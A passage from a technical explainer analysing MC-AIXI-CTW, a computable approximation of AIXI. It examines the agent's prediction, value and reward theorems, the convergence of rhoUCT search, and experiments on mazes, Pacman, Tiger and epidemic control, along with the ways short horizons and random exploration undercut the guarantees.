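1. Run rhoUCT from the current history until the time or the number of simulations is used up.
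2. Take the best action found or, with a certain probability, a random one.
3. Add the bits of the action to the history without changing any counts.
4. Receive the real percept and update each tree permanently with its bit.
5. Add the percept to the history. Optionally, keep the part of the search tree that starts from this new history and delete the rest.

Rewards are part of the percept, so the agent also has to learn them one bit at a time. Veness and colleagues write each reward as a binary number, first adding a constant if some rewards are negative. In their cheese maze, rewards from −10 to 10 become numbers from 0 to 20, which need five bits. Five bits can also represent 21 to 31, and CTW gives every sequence some probability, so a simulation may include rewards that never occur in the maze.

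### The two action formulas

AIXI's action in cycle $t$, written with probabilistic environments, is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \bigl[r_t + \dots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

If MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW) could carry out its planning exactly, its action would be

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_n} \sum_{e_n} \bigl[r_t + \dots + r_n\bigr] \sum_{S_1, \dots, S_L} 2^{-\Gamma(S_1) - \dots - \Gamma(S_L)}\, \Pr(e_{1:n} \mid S_1, \dots, S_L, a_{1:n})$$

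where $L$ is the number of bits in a percept and $n = t + H - 1$ is the last cycle within the search horizon. The formulas have the same structure, but the agent as run differs from AIXI in five ways:

1. Combinations of trees with bounded depth replace all programs.
2. The code length of the trees replaces Kolmogorov complexity.
3. Sampled futures replace the exact expectimax calculation.
4. A short, fixed horizon replaces the agent's remaining lifetime.
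5. Random actions replace most of the exploration that a Bayesian agent would plan for itself.

The change of model class removes the source of AIXI's incomputability. A tree always gives a probability for the next bit, so no hypothesis ever falls silent and the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to one. In exchange, the agent can use only the recent past to choose which counts to consult. The settings that Veness and colleagues chose show how recent:

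| Task | Bits per cycle | Trees | Context depth $D$ | Cycles covered by $D$ | Search horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 3 | 2 | 32 | 10.7 | 10 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 2 | 96 | 24 | 12 |
| Cheese maze | 11 | 9 | 96 | 8.7 | 8 |
| Kuhn poker | 8 | 7 | 42 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 21 | 64 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Pacman | 26 | 24 | 96 | 3.7 | 4 |

Veness and colleagues note that both formulas have a prior that favours simple models. The two priors measure simplicity very differently. Suppose each bit in a sequence repeats the bit 20 places earlier. A short program can express this rule, so the rule has low Kolmogorov complexity. A prediction suffix tree must split on the 19 more recent bits before it can use the twentieth, so it needs about a million leaves. If the maximum depth is 96, the code for this tree is about two million bits long. The agent would also have to learn the rule separately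 at each leaf.

AIXI can plan for its entire remaining life in every cycle. Veness and colleagues found this computationally infeasible even with sampling, so they gave MC-AIXI-CTW a short horizon, the longest their computing resources allowed. They argue that a little planning is enough in many tasks once the agent has a good model.

A short horizon also reduces planned exploration. RhoUCT recommends an informative action only if the information leads to enough extra reward before the horizon. With the four-step horizon used for Pacman, the toy agent would be indifferent, and with the two-step horizon used for Kuhn poker, it would always go left.

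Veness and colleagues therefore make the agent act at random with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$ in cycle $t$ while it is learning. In some tasks, most of the agent's early actions are random, although they describe this exploration as occasional. In tic-tac-toe, $\varepsilon$ is 0.9999 and $\gamma$ is 0.999999, so the probability starts near one and is still about 0.61 after 500,000 cycles. Over that period, the agent chooses about 79% of its actions at random, so it learns the model it uses afterwards mostly from random moves rather than moves chosen by the planner.

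## Which guarantees does MC-AIXI-CTW keep?

Veness and colleagues support MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW) with three theorems, on its predictions, value estimates and long-run reward. The prediction theorem applies to the program they ran, but covers far fewer environments than AIXI's version. The reward theorem requires an agent that plans to the end of its life, but their program plans only 2 to 12 cycles ahead.

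### Prediction error

Theorem 1 is the general bound for Bayesian mixtures that gave AIXI its limit of $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For any true environment $\mu$ and any sequence of $b$ actions, the expected total squared error of the mixture's predictions is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\,\bigl\{-\ln w_\rho + D_b(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\bigr\}$$

The minimum is over the models $\rho$ in the class, $w_\rho$ is the prior weight of $\rho$, and $D_b$ is the relative entropy over $b$ cycles, which measures how far $\rho$'s probabilities are from the true ones. The first term accounts for the need to find $\rho$ among the alternatives, and the second accounts for $\rho$'s own errors.

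If the class contains $\mu$, we can choose $\rho = \mu$ and the second term is zero. FAC-CTW's class does not contain even a coin with a fixed bias, because every model in it keeps adjusting its probabilities with the KT estimator. Lemma 3 shows that this costs little. Suppose that one prediction suffix tree with fixed probabilities can describe each of the $k$ percept bits, and that these trees fit within the context depth. If tree $j$ has $L_j$ leaves, then some $\rho$ in the class satisfies

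$$D_b(\mu\,\|\,\rho) \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_j\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{b}{L_j}\right), \qquad \gamma(z) = \tfrac12\log z + 1 \ \text{ for } z \ge 1$$

and $\gamma(z) = z$ for smaller $z$. Every stationary $n$-Markov environment meets the condition if the context is deep enough.

Veness and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm. They take the bound from Willems and colleagues, who count in bits and use base 2, while the relative entropy here uses natural logarithms. The bound is true with either base, and the figures below use the natural logarithm, which gives the tighter bound.

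One example is a bandit problem with one action bit and one reward bit. Going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and going right gives it with probability 0.9. The correct tree splits once, on the action, so it has two leaves and takes three bits to encode.

| Cycles | Cost of finding the tree | Cost of learning two probabilities | Bound on total squared error | Per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
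| 100 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 15.1 | 17.2 | 0.000017 |

AIXI's bound for this bandit stays constant, because its class includes an environment with probabilities of exactly 0.6 and 0.9. FAC-CTW's bound grows logarithmically, so the average error per cycle goes to zero. The short horizon and random exploration don't affect this result, because it holds for every sequence of actions and CTW computes its mixture exactly.

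### What falls out of the context

The depth condition is much harder to satisfy. In Pacman, a context of 96 bits covers only about 3.7 cycles of 26 bits each. If Pacman saw a ghost five moves ago and has not seen it since, the context no longer includes the sighting. It also doesn't show which pellets he ate ten moves ago, although this affects what he will see when he goes back. The game is therefore outside the class that Lemma 3 covers.

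The Tiger problem, another of the test tasks, also can't, strictly speaking, be predicted exactly from a fixed number of recent cycles. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening gives a report of its location that is correct 85% of the time. If an agent listens 20 times in a row, the first report is still evidence about what the next one will be. The agent's context covers only 8.7 cycles, at 11 bits per cycle. This limit hardly matters, since eight matching reports already put the odds that the tiger is where they say at about a million to one.

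Forgetting does much more harm in other environments. Suppose an agent plays games of 20 cycles. In each cycle it goes left or right, then receives one observation bit and one reward bit. Its first action in each game sets a hidden lever to the left or right. In cycle 20 the observation bit reports that a bell has rung, and the reward is 1 if the lever is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. There are no other rewards, so the first action determines the agent's reward for the whole game.

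Each cycle takes three bits. With a context depth of 32, the depth Veness and colleagues used for their 1d-maze, the lever action stays in the context until cycle 11 and has dropped out by cycle 12. When the bell rings, the context reaches back only to cycle 10. If the agent has been setting the lever at random, half of all bells have been followed by a reward, whatever the recent context. The model therefore predicts a reward with probability 1/2, although the true probability is always 0 or 1.

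The reward bit alone adds about 0.5 to the squared error and $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) to the relative entropy in every game. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of games, reaching about 500 and 693 after 1,000 games. Theorem 1 still holds, but it no longer implies that the error per cycle approaches zero.

A longer planning horizon wouldn't help, because the planner draws its simulated percepts from the same model. The lever drops out of the context in a simulation as it does in reality, so both settings appear to lead to the same reward. The agent has no reason to prefer left, and if it keeps choosing at random, it wins half the games. AIXI's predictions would soon become accurate here, since a short program describes the whole environment.

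The trees keep their counts forever. If the lever could move only once in the agent's life, the same reward would always follow the bell, and the counts would soon reflect this. FAC-CTW records how often something has happened after a given context, but not which distant event came before it.

A tree of depth 64 could reach back to the lever, but it would also have to split on the 19 actions since then. Like the tree for the rule about the bit 20 places back, it would need about a million leaves. If the agent acts at random in between, a given context comes up about once in a million games. Lemma 3's bound isn't useful here until cycles outnumber leaves, because until then $\gamma(z) = z$ and the bound rises by one every cycle. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would need prohibitive amounts of experience where only a large tree predicts well.

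They suggest replacing the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the whole history. With the question "did this game start with a left?", the tree would need only a few splits, and the fast recursion would still work. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) develops a similar idea, in which CTW runs on logical features of the history, so the designer has to know which features matter.

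The theory of CTW outside the agent setting also relies on the source fitting the trees. A convergence result in *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022), for example, assumes an ergodic source whose minimal tree is within the maximum depth. When the source doesn't fit, a leaf's estimate can still settle on the long-run frequency of a 1 after its context, but for an agent this frequency may depend on its own behaviour. If the agent set the lever to the left in 79% of games, it would come to expect a reward with 79% probability at each bell, and this estimate would be out of date as soon as the agent changed its policy.

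### Value estimates

Theorem 2 extends the prediction bound to values. Let $v_\mu(\pi)$ be the true expected reward from following a policy $\pi$ for the next $H$ cycles, or until the agent's life ends if that is sooner, and let $v_\Upsilon(\pi)$ be FAC-CTW's estimate of it. Under the same condition on $\mu$ as in Lemma 3, with rewards between 0 and $r_{max}$ and a lifetime of $b$ cycles,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v_\Upsilon(\pi) - v_\mu(\pi))^2\bigr] \le 2H^3 r_{max}^2\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Gamma(S_j) + \sum_{j=1}^{k}L_j\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{b}{L_j}\right)\right]$$

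where $\Gamma(S_j)$ is the code length of tree $j$. The values are conditional on the history up to cycle $t$, and the expectation is over histories that $\mu$ produces.

The bracketed term is a slightly looser form of the prediction bound. Two of the three factors of $H$ appear because an error in the probabilities can change the value by as much as the maximum total reward, $H r_{max}$, and the theorem bounds the squared error. The third appears because one badly predicted cycle can distort up to $H$ successive value estimates.

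There is also a trivial bound. Both values lie between 0 and $H r_{max}$, so the sum of squared errors can never exceed $b H^2 r_{max}^2$. For the bandit above, with a horizon of five cycles, the two bounds are as follows:

| Lifetime | Theorem 2 | Trivial bound | Root-mean-square error that Theorem 2 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,228 | 2,500 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,804 | 25,000 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,531 | 25,000,000 | 0.07 |

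The value itself is between 0 and 5, so after 100 cycles the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and after a million it guarantees quite accurate estimates. (With base-2 logarithms, the figure for 1,000 cycles would be 3,491.)

The guarantee takes much longer to become useful in larger problems. Suppose an environment had Pacman's 24 percept bits, and each bit took a tree with 1,000 leaves, none at the maximum depth, to describe. With a horizon of four, Theorem 2 would improve on the trivial bound only after about 1.26 million cycles.

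Theorem 2 is about the value of a given policy. Veness and colleagues point out that this includes the policy of always taking the best action according to FAC-CTW, so the agent's estimate of its own future reward becomes accurate. As with AIXI, the agent can still perform poorly. Suppose an agent in the bandit example plans one cycle ahead and, for simplicity, uses only the tree that splits on the action. If its first attempt at going right brings no reward, which has a probability of 0.1, its estimate for right drops to 1/4. It then goes left for as long as its estimate for left stays above 1/4, which may be forever. If it never switches back, it earns an average of 0.6 per cycle and comes to estimate this correctly, although going right would earn 0.9.

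### Long-run reward

Of the three theorems, only Theorem 3 is about how well the agent acts. It assumes a countable class of stationary, ergodic $n$-Markov environments and a mixture that gives each a positive weight. For each lifetime $b$, let $\pi_b$ be the policy that maximises expected reward under the mixture from each cycle to the end of that lifetime. These policies are self-optimising, meaning that as $b$ grows, the average reward of $\pi_b$ approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. The theorem compares agents with increasingly long lifetimes, so it does not show that a single agent improves as it ages.

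Veness and colleagues call an environment ergodic if some policy would meet every possible stretch of $n$ cycles infinitely often. This is weaker than requiring it of every policy, but it still rules out traps. In the earlier trap, the first action leads to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. That environment is stationary and 1-Markov, since each later reward is the same as the one before. FAC-CTW can therefore predict it, and an agent that made the wrong choice will predict rewards of 0 with growing accuracy. But Theorem 3 does not apply, because no policy can meet both rewards infinitely often, so the environment isn't ergodic.

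The proof uses Hutter's self-optimising theorem, from *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. A policy's shortfall in an environment is the gap between its average reward and the best possible average reward. The Bayesian policy has the smallest weighted average shortfall across all environments, using the prior weights. If the class has a self-optimising policy, that policy's weighted average shortfall goes to zero, so the Bayesian policy's must too. No shortfall is negative, so if the true environment has weight $w$, the shortfall there is at most $1/w$ times the weighted average. With a weight of 1/1,000 and a weighted average shortfall of 0.00001, the agent loses at most 0.01 reward per cycle on average.

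This last step fails for FAC-CTW. The KT estimator averages over every bias between 0 and 1, so the class contains uncountably many fixed-probability environments, each with prior weight zero. Dividing by $w$ then gives no bound. Veness and colleagues admit that their argument for the actual agent "isn't completely rigorous" for this reason, and leave the theorem for continuous mixtures to future work.

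One possible repair is to replace the KT estimator at each leaf with a mixture over a fine grid of biases. The class would then be countable, and the agent would behave almost identically. If the true probability were 1/3 and the grid had steps of 0.001, the nearest value would be 0.333. The mismatch would add about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ to the relative entropy each time the agent used that leaf, or about 0.25 after a million uses. This seems good enough for any practical purpose.

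If the grid leaves out 0 and 1, every percept always remains possible, so every environment in the class is ergodic. But the agent then assigns zero probability to making a permanent mistake. The KT estimator has nearly the same effect, because it gives zero prior probability to a bias of exactly 0 or 1. Because its prior rules out traps, FAC-CTW comes close to having a guarantee like Theorem 3, which AIXI lacks because its class includes traps.

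The more serious gap is the horizon. Suppose an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.1 per cycle, or take a five-cycle walk that gives 0 for the first four cycles and 1 in the fifth, when it gets home. Always walking averages 0.2 per cycle. An agent that looks four cycles ahead compares 0.4 for staying with 0 for walking, so it stays. It earns half the possible reward forever, even with a perfect model and exact planning. This environment is stationary and ergodic, and it is 1-Markov if the observation shows where the agent is. So MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW) with a fixed short horizon is not self-optimising in the class that Theorem 3 covers.

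### Does the search find the best action?

These theorems assume that the agent computes expected values exactly. RhoUCT only estimates them, so Veness and colleagues also need its estimates to converge to the expectimax values as the number of simulations grows. They take this convergence from a proof by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who introduced UCT for Markov decision processes. An agent's whole history can serve as the state of such a process, so the result would carry over directly.

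Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof contains a mistake. UCT's exploration bonus comes from bandit problems, where each slot machine's payouts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a search tree, the reward for an action depends on the search's choices further down, which change as it learns. The proof needs the probability of a large error to fall exponentially with the number of simulations, but one step assumes a form of independence that doesn't hold. Shah and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the exponential rate may be unattainable even in ordinary bandit problems.

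Shah and colleagues repair the result by changing the algorithm. If a node has been visited $t$ times and an action tried there $s$ times, rhoUCT's bonus for that action is proportional to $\sqrt{\log t / s}$, and theirs is proportional to $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$. With 10,000 visits to the node and 100 tries of the action, these expressions equal about 0.3 and 1. If the node's visits rise to 100 million while the action's tries stay at 100, they equal about 0.4 and 10, so the modified search returns to neglected actions much more often. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the repaired proof covers only deterministic dynamics, and Cömer and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to random dynamics in 2025. RhoUCT uses the logarithmic bonus, and its percepts are random. It may still converge, but the proof originally relied on for that claim does not establish it.

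Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this with a chain of $D$ steps, at each of which the agent can stop or continue. With $D = 10$, stopping immediately gives 0.9, stopping one step later gives 0.8, and so on down to 0, but continuing ten times gives 1. Until the search has reached the end of the chain, stopping looks better at every step. The search therefore spends most of its simulations stopping at the first step. When it does continue, it mostly stops at the second, and so on down the chain.

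*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an error in the original proof and confirmed that the number of simulations can grow like a tower of exponentials, $e^{e^{e^{\cdots}}}$, whose height increases with $D$. Its formula gives at least $e^{32}$, or about $8 \times 10^{13}$, simulations for a chain of 16 steps. For 20 steps, it gives a number with far more than a hundred trillion digits, whereas trying every sequence of 20 actions would take about a million simulations.

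At the horizons Veness and colleagues used, the proof gives a lower bound of only $2^{D-1}$ simulations, because the tower of exponentials starts at longer horizons. The bound is 8 simulations for a horizon of 4 and 2,048 for a horizon of 12, while the agent used 500 during learning. RhoUCT's random rollouts might reach the end of the chain sooner by luck, but a random sequence of 12 actions has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing so.

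These are worst cases. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that such results don't explain why UCT does so well at Go with a limited number of simulations. Orseau and Munos prove a similar bound, doubly exponential in $D$, for the search rule in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, assuming that the program initially weights all moves equally. Yet those programs played superbly. Coquelin and Munos also describe a safer version of UCT with a bound that is only exponential in $D$, but it samples the first actions almost evenly for a long time, even if one branch contains only zeros.

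Even if the convergence result is true, it applies only in a limit that the program never gets close to in its larger tasks. Veness and colleagues note that the search tree becomes the full expectimax tree only as the number of simulations goes to infinity, and Pacman's full tree is far too large to cover.

### Exploration with a short horizon

Veness and colleagues claim that rhoUCT explores whenever the information would increase later reward by more than the reward given up to get it. They claim this only "in principle", assuming unlimited computation and a model class that contains the true environment. With a short horizon, the agent counts very little of the increase in later reward.

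Suppose trying a new action reduces reward by one unit now and has a 10% chance of revealing a way to earn one extra unit in every later cycle. With a horizon of $H$, the expected benefit is $0.1(H-1)$. An agent that plans for a million remaining cycles expects a benefit of about 100,000 units, so it tries the action. With Pacman's horizon of four, the expected benefit is only 0.3 units, less than the one unit lost. The agent never tries the action, because the horizon moves forward with it and the calculation gives 0.3 every cycle.

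MC-AIXI-CTW therefore depends on its random actions. It takes one in cycle $t$ with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$, so the expected total over an unlimited life is about $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 90 in the 1d-maze and 100,000 in Pacman. Because this total is finite, the agent almost certainly stops exploring at random at some point. If an important situation first arises after that, the agent may never try the best action in it. A probability that shrank like $1/t$ would keep random exploration going forever, but the agent would also make more mistakes.

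Random exploration is also dangerous where there are traps. If one of Pacman's four actions were fatal in one cycle out of every 10,000, about 10 of the 100,000 random actions would fall on such cycles, and the chance of avoiding the fatal action every time would be $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 6%. This holds even if the model predicts disaster, because the random actions are chosen without using the model. AIXI would refuse an action it believed to be fatal. The test tasks do not expose this danger. When a ghost catches Pacman, he loses 50 points and the game restarts.

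The table below separates the agent defined by FAC-CTW with exact planning from the program that Veness and colleagues ran.

| Guarantee | AIXI | FAC-CTW with exact planning | Program as run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions for the actions taken | Total error at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in every computable environment | Total error grows at most logarithmically in stationary $n$-Markov environments within the context depth; it can grow linearly elsewhere | Same as with exact planning |
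| Accurate estimates of the value of its own policy | They converge in every computable environment | For a fixed horizon, the mean squared error goes to zero in the same limited class | No bound for a fixed number of simulations |
| Best action under its own beliefs | Yes, by definition | Yes, up to the chosen horizon | Only in the limit of infinitely many simulations, and the original proof of this is flawed |
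| Best long-run average reward | No; its class contains traps | Proved for a countable class of ergodic environments and planning to the end of life; not rigorous for FAC-CTW itself | No; a short horizon can rule it out even in an ergodic environment |
| Exploration that weighs benefits against costs | Yes, according to its prior | Yes, if it plans to the end of its life | Only for benefits within 2 to 12 cycles; otherwise random |
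| Avoidance of traps | Only those that its beliefs warn it about | None; its prior gives permanent traps zero probability | None; random actions ignore predicted harm |
| Computable | No | Yes, but the time grows exponentially with the horizon | Yes |

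## What have experiments with AIXI approximations shown?

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW) on eight small tasks and a partially observable version of Pacman. The agent was not given the rules of any task, but it eventually played close to optimally in the eight small ones. Later experiments tested richer models and agents with stronger theoretical guarantees than AIXI's. No theorem covers the rewards these programs collected, so their scores are the main evidence of how well they work.

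### Eight small tasks

In most of the tasks, the agent cannot observe its full situation. Every observation is the same in the 1d-maze (a row of four cells) and the 4 × 4 grid, so the agent has to work out its position from its own moves and rewards. In the cheese maze, it senses only the walls next to it, and several places look alike. In the Tiger problem, opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the door with the gold gives 10, and listening gives −1. Extended Tiger adds a chair and raises the reward for the gold to 30. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it can open a door.

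The other three tasks are games. The tic-tac-toe opponent moves at random, and the rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeats rock after winning with it. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and two actions, the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy that limits the agent to winning an average of 1/18 of a chip per round.

Veness and colleagues switched off the agent's random exploration at various points in its learning and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal play. The last column gives the score when a simpler planner replaced rhoUCT.

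| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action | Reward per cycle, rhoUCT | Reward per cycle, one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
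| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These are large amounts of computation and experience for such small problems. At 12.6 seconds per action, a single evaluation of 5,000 cycles takes 17.5 hours. Kuhn poker needs little search but 5 million cycles of experience, probably because good and mediocre play differ by so little that luck makes them hard to tell apart without many rounds. Luck also affects the evaluation. With one or two chips at stake, it typically shifts an average over 5,000 rounds by about 0.02, so a score of 0.06 could reflect optimal play or something slightly worse.

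### When planning matters

The simpler planner tries each possible action, follows it with random actions up to the horizon, and picks the one with the best average reward, without building a search tree. In six of the eight tasks, its score is within 0.03 of rhoUCT's. Veness and colleagues suspect that their tasks depend more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

Extended Tiger is the clear exception. Even when the agent has listened long enough to be sure where the gold is, standing up and then opening a door at random earns 30 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −35. Standing up therefore looks worse to the simpler planner than listening again. An agent that listened forever would average −1 per cycle, close to the −0.97 that the simpler planner scored. RhoUCT learns during its simulations to choose the right door after standing up, so it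 values standing up correctly. The two planners do equally well in the ordinary Tiger problem, where the agent can open a door without standing up first.

Rock-paper-scissors also rewards some foresight. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, which happens a third of the time, and then play paper to beat the repeated rock. The rounds with scissors average zero, and one round in four is a certain win, so the best possible average is 0.25, which RhoUCT reached.

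### Two rival agents

Veness and colleagues compared their agent, MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW), with U-Tree and Active-LZ, two earlier programs that also learn from histories. U-Tree sorts histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test finds that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ bases its predictions on Lempel-Ziv data compression. MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW) matched or beat both on every task where the earlier programs could run.

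The rival algorithms' theoretical guarantees were a poor guide to their results. Active-LZ is provably asymptotically optimal in every $n$-Markov environment, but it learned much more slowly than U-Tree and MC-AIXI-CTW. It keeps separate statistics for every context, while CTW's prior makes it rely on short contexts until longer ones have enough data. U-Tree has no performance guarantee and can get stuck with a bad set of states, but it did well on most tasks.

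Computing time also limited the comparison. U-Tree took up to two days to run 50,000 cycles. Veness and colleagues could not run Active-LZ on tic-tac-toe because the algorithm has to go through every possible percept in each cycle, and the game has 19,683 observations.

### Pacman

The Pacman task is far larger, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze without a map. It senses the walls around it, ghosts and food in its line of sight, and whether food is within a distance of 2, 3 or 4. It loses 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 when a ghost catches it, and gains 10 for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

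MC-AIXI-CTW's Pac-Man score rose with more experience and more simulations per move. After watching the agent play, Veness and colleagues reported that it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby.

The four-cycle horizon may explain both weaknesses. The listed rewards include none for catching a ghost, so chasing one would increase the agent's reward only indirectly, and probably beyond the planner's horizon. In an empty corridor, every direction may yield the same reward over the next four moves, so the agent has no reason to keep going one way.

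The Pacman test didn't compare the agent with any other, and nobody knows the optimal score. The test shows that the method can improve on a large problem, but not how far it remains from good play. The game is also outside the class of environments that the prediction theorem covers, and without an optimal score we can't tell how much this lowers the agent's score.

### What these tests leave out

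AIXI is supposed to be one agent for all environments, but Veness and colleagues chose a context depth, a horizon and an exploration schedule for each task. These choices depend on knowledge about the task. For example, a horizon of two cycles is enough for Kuhn poker because the agent makes only one decision per round, and choosing that horizon requires knowing this. The experiments therefore don't show that a single fixed program can learn all nine tasks.

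The tests used horizons of at most 12 cycles, so they provide little evidence about longer plans. No mistake in the tests is permanent, so an agent can explore at random for thousands of cycles and still score well in the evaluation. None of the tasks lets the agent interfere with its own reward or includes an operator who might want to stop it, so the results provide no evidence about safety.

Veness and colleagues warned that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, but they did not design a task to find out how it fails when its model class is too small.

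### Agents with stronger theorems

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested whether agents with better guarantees than AIXI also earn more reward. The main test was a 10 × 10 maze containing a hidden dispenser that pays 100 points with probability 0.75 in each cycle the agent spends there. Each step costs 1 point and each collision with a wall costs 10. The agent knows the layout but not the dispenser's location, so it needs at most 100 hypotheses, one for each tile. It can therefore do exact Bayesian learning, and its model class is certain to contain the true environment.

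One agent, AIξ, chooses actions as AIXI does but considers only a small class of environments. Another uses Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal, unlike AIXI. Both planned with rhoUCT, using 600 simulations and a horizon of six steps. Averaged over 50 runs, Thompson sampling did clearly worse than AIξ.

Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons why the Thompson agent does worse than AIξ. First, it picks one tile at random, weighted by its beliefs, then goes there and waits for the whole planning horizon. A single cycle without a reward is strong evidence against that tile, so most of the waiting is wasted. Second, if the chosen tile is more than six steps away, the search finds no reward to guide the agent. AIξ considers all the tiles at once. As it rules some out, its belief in the others rises, so it keeps moving.

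The optimality theorem assumes that the agent follows each sampled hypothesis over an effective horizon long enough to include nearly all of the discounted reward. With the discount of 0.99 used here, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight, and the first six carry only about 6%. The theorem therefore does not cover the agent that Aslanides and colleagues tested. When they gave both agents a horizon of ten and 100 milliseconds per action, the gap narrowed, because planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with a hundred.

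The short horizon also made AIξ do worse when the dispenser was more reliable. If the dispenser always gives a reward, one visit is enough to rule out a tile, so the agent quickly eliminates everything nearby and then has no possible reward within six steps to guide it. With a reward probability of 0.75, nearby tiles remain possible locations for longer. No theorem about exact planning would predict that faster learning makes the agent perform worse.

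AIξ earned more reward with a different model that kept separate beliefs about each tile, including whether it was a wall. This agent had more to learn and explored more, but it also mostly stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. In one 20 × 20 maze, it settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. This resembles Orseau's "good enough" effect, but on a small scale and with an ordinary program.

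Other agents in the study sought information instead of points. One received a reward whenever its uncertainty fell. In an illustrated run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had seen over 90% of the maze by cycle 440. Two related agents sought percepts to which their model assigned low probability. With the hundred-tile model, they stayed at the dispenser because it gave out points at random and never became predictable.

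### Better features for an epidemic

The agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* runs CTW on logical features of the history, and its main test was controlling a simulated epidemic. The disease spreads through a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 links, taken from email contacts. The agent sees incomplete test results and can quarantine or vaccinate groups of people according to how central they are in the network. It loses reward for these measures and for each positive test, and gets a bonus if the disease dies out.

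The designers supplied 1,489 yes-or-no features, such as whether the observed infection rate was above a certain level. A selection procedure kept the features that helped identify when a particular reward was likely, and CTW then averaged over trees built from them. With a weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. It mostly vaccinated when the vaccine was strong, and quarantined people only at certain times.

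It also kept paying to vaccinate people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. The features did not contain enough information for it to learn this, so more experience would not have fixed the mistake. The agent also did poorly when a random forest, a standard method, selected the features: its performance did not improve and even declined.

The agent matched or outperformed U-Tree and a similar method, PARSS-DT, on four simpler tasks, and clearly outperformed them on the epidemic task. Under the paper's theorem, reward predictions converge quickly if the supplied features can model the environment. The theorem covers the CTW calculation once the features are fixed, but it does not guarantee that the selection procedure keeps the necessary features or that the search turns good predictions into good actions.

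*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) introduces DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that can be given new models by an operator while it is running. The agent weights each model by how well that model has predicted rewards, and it treats a new model as though it had predicted exactly as well as the agent up to that point. If a new model instead started with the weight of the one it replaced, and the old model had predicted badly, the new one could have too little influence for a long time. For example, if the old model's total log loss was 50 higher than the agent's, the new model's starting weight would be about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times too small.

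In the experiments, a script acted as the operator. Every 4,000 steps it replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one. The share of useful features in new models started at 5% and rose in steps of five percentage points. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on rock-paper-scissors, the epidemic, and a small taxi task in which the agent delivers passengers. On the epidemic and taxi tasks, the agent did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT, and it improved sooner than a version in which new models inherited old weights. In rock-paper-scissors it was less stable than U-Tree at first, but eventually played optimally.

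The scores depend heavily on what the script supplied, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves much of the learning to the human expert. Their theorem has a similar limit. It bounds the squared difference between the agent's value estimates and those of the best sequence of supplied models by

$$4kH^3 r_{max}^2 \log N$$

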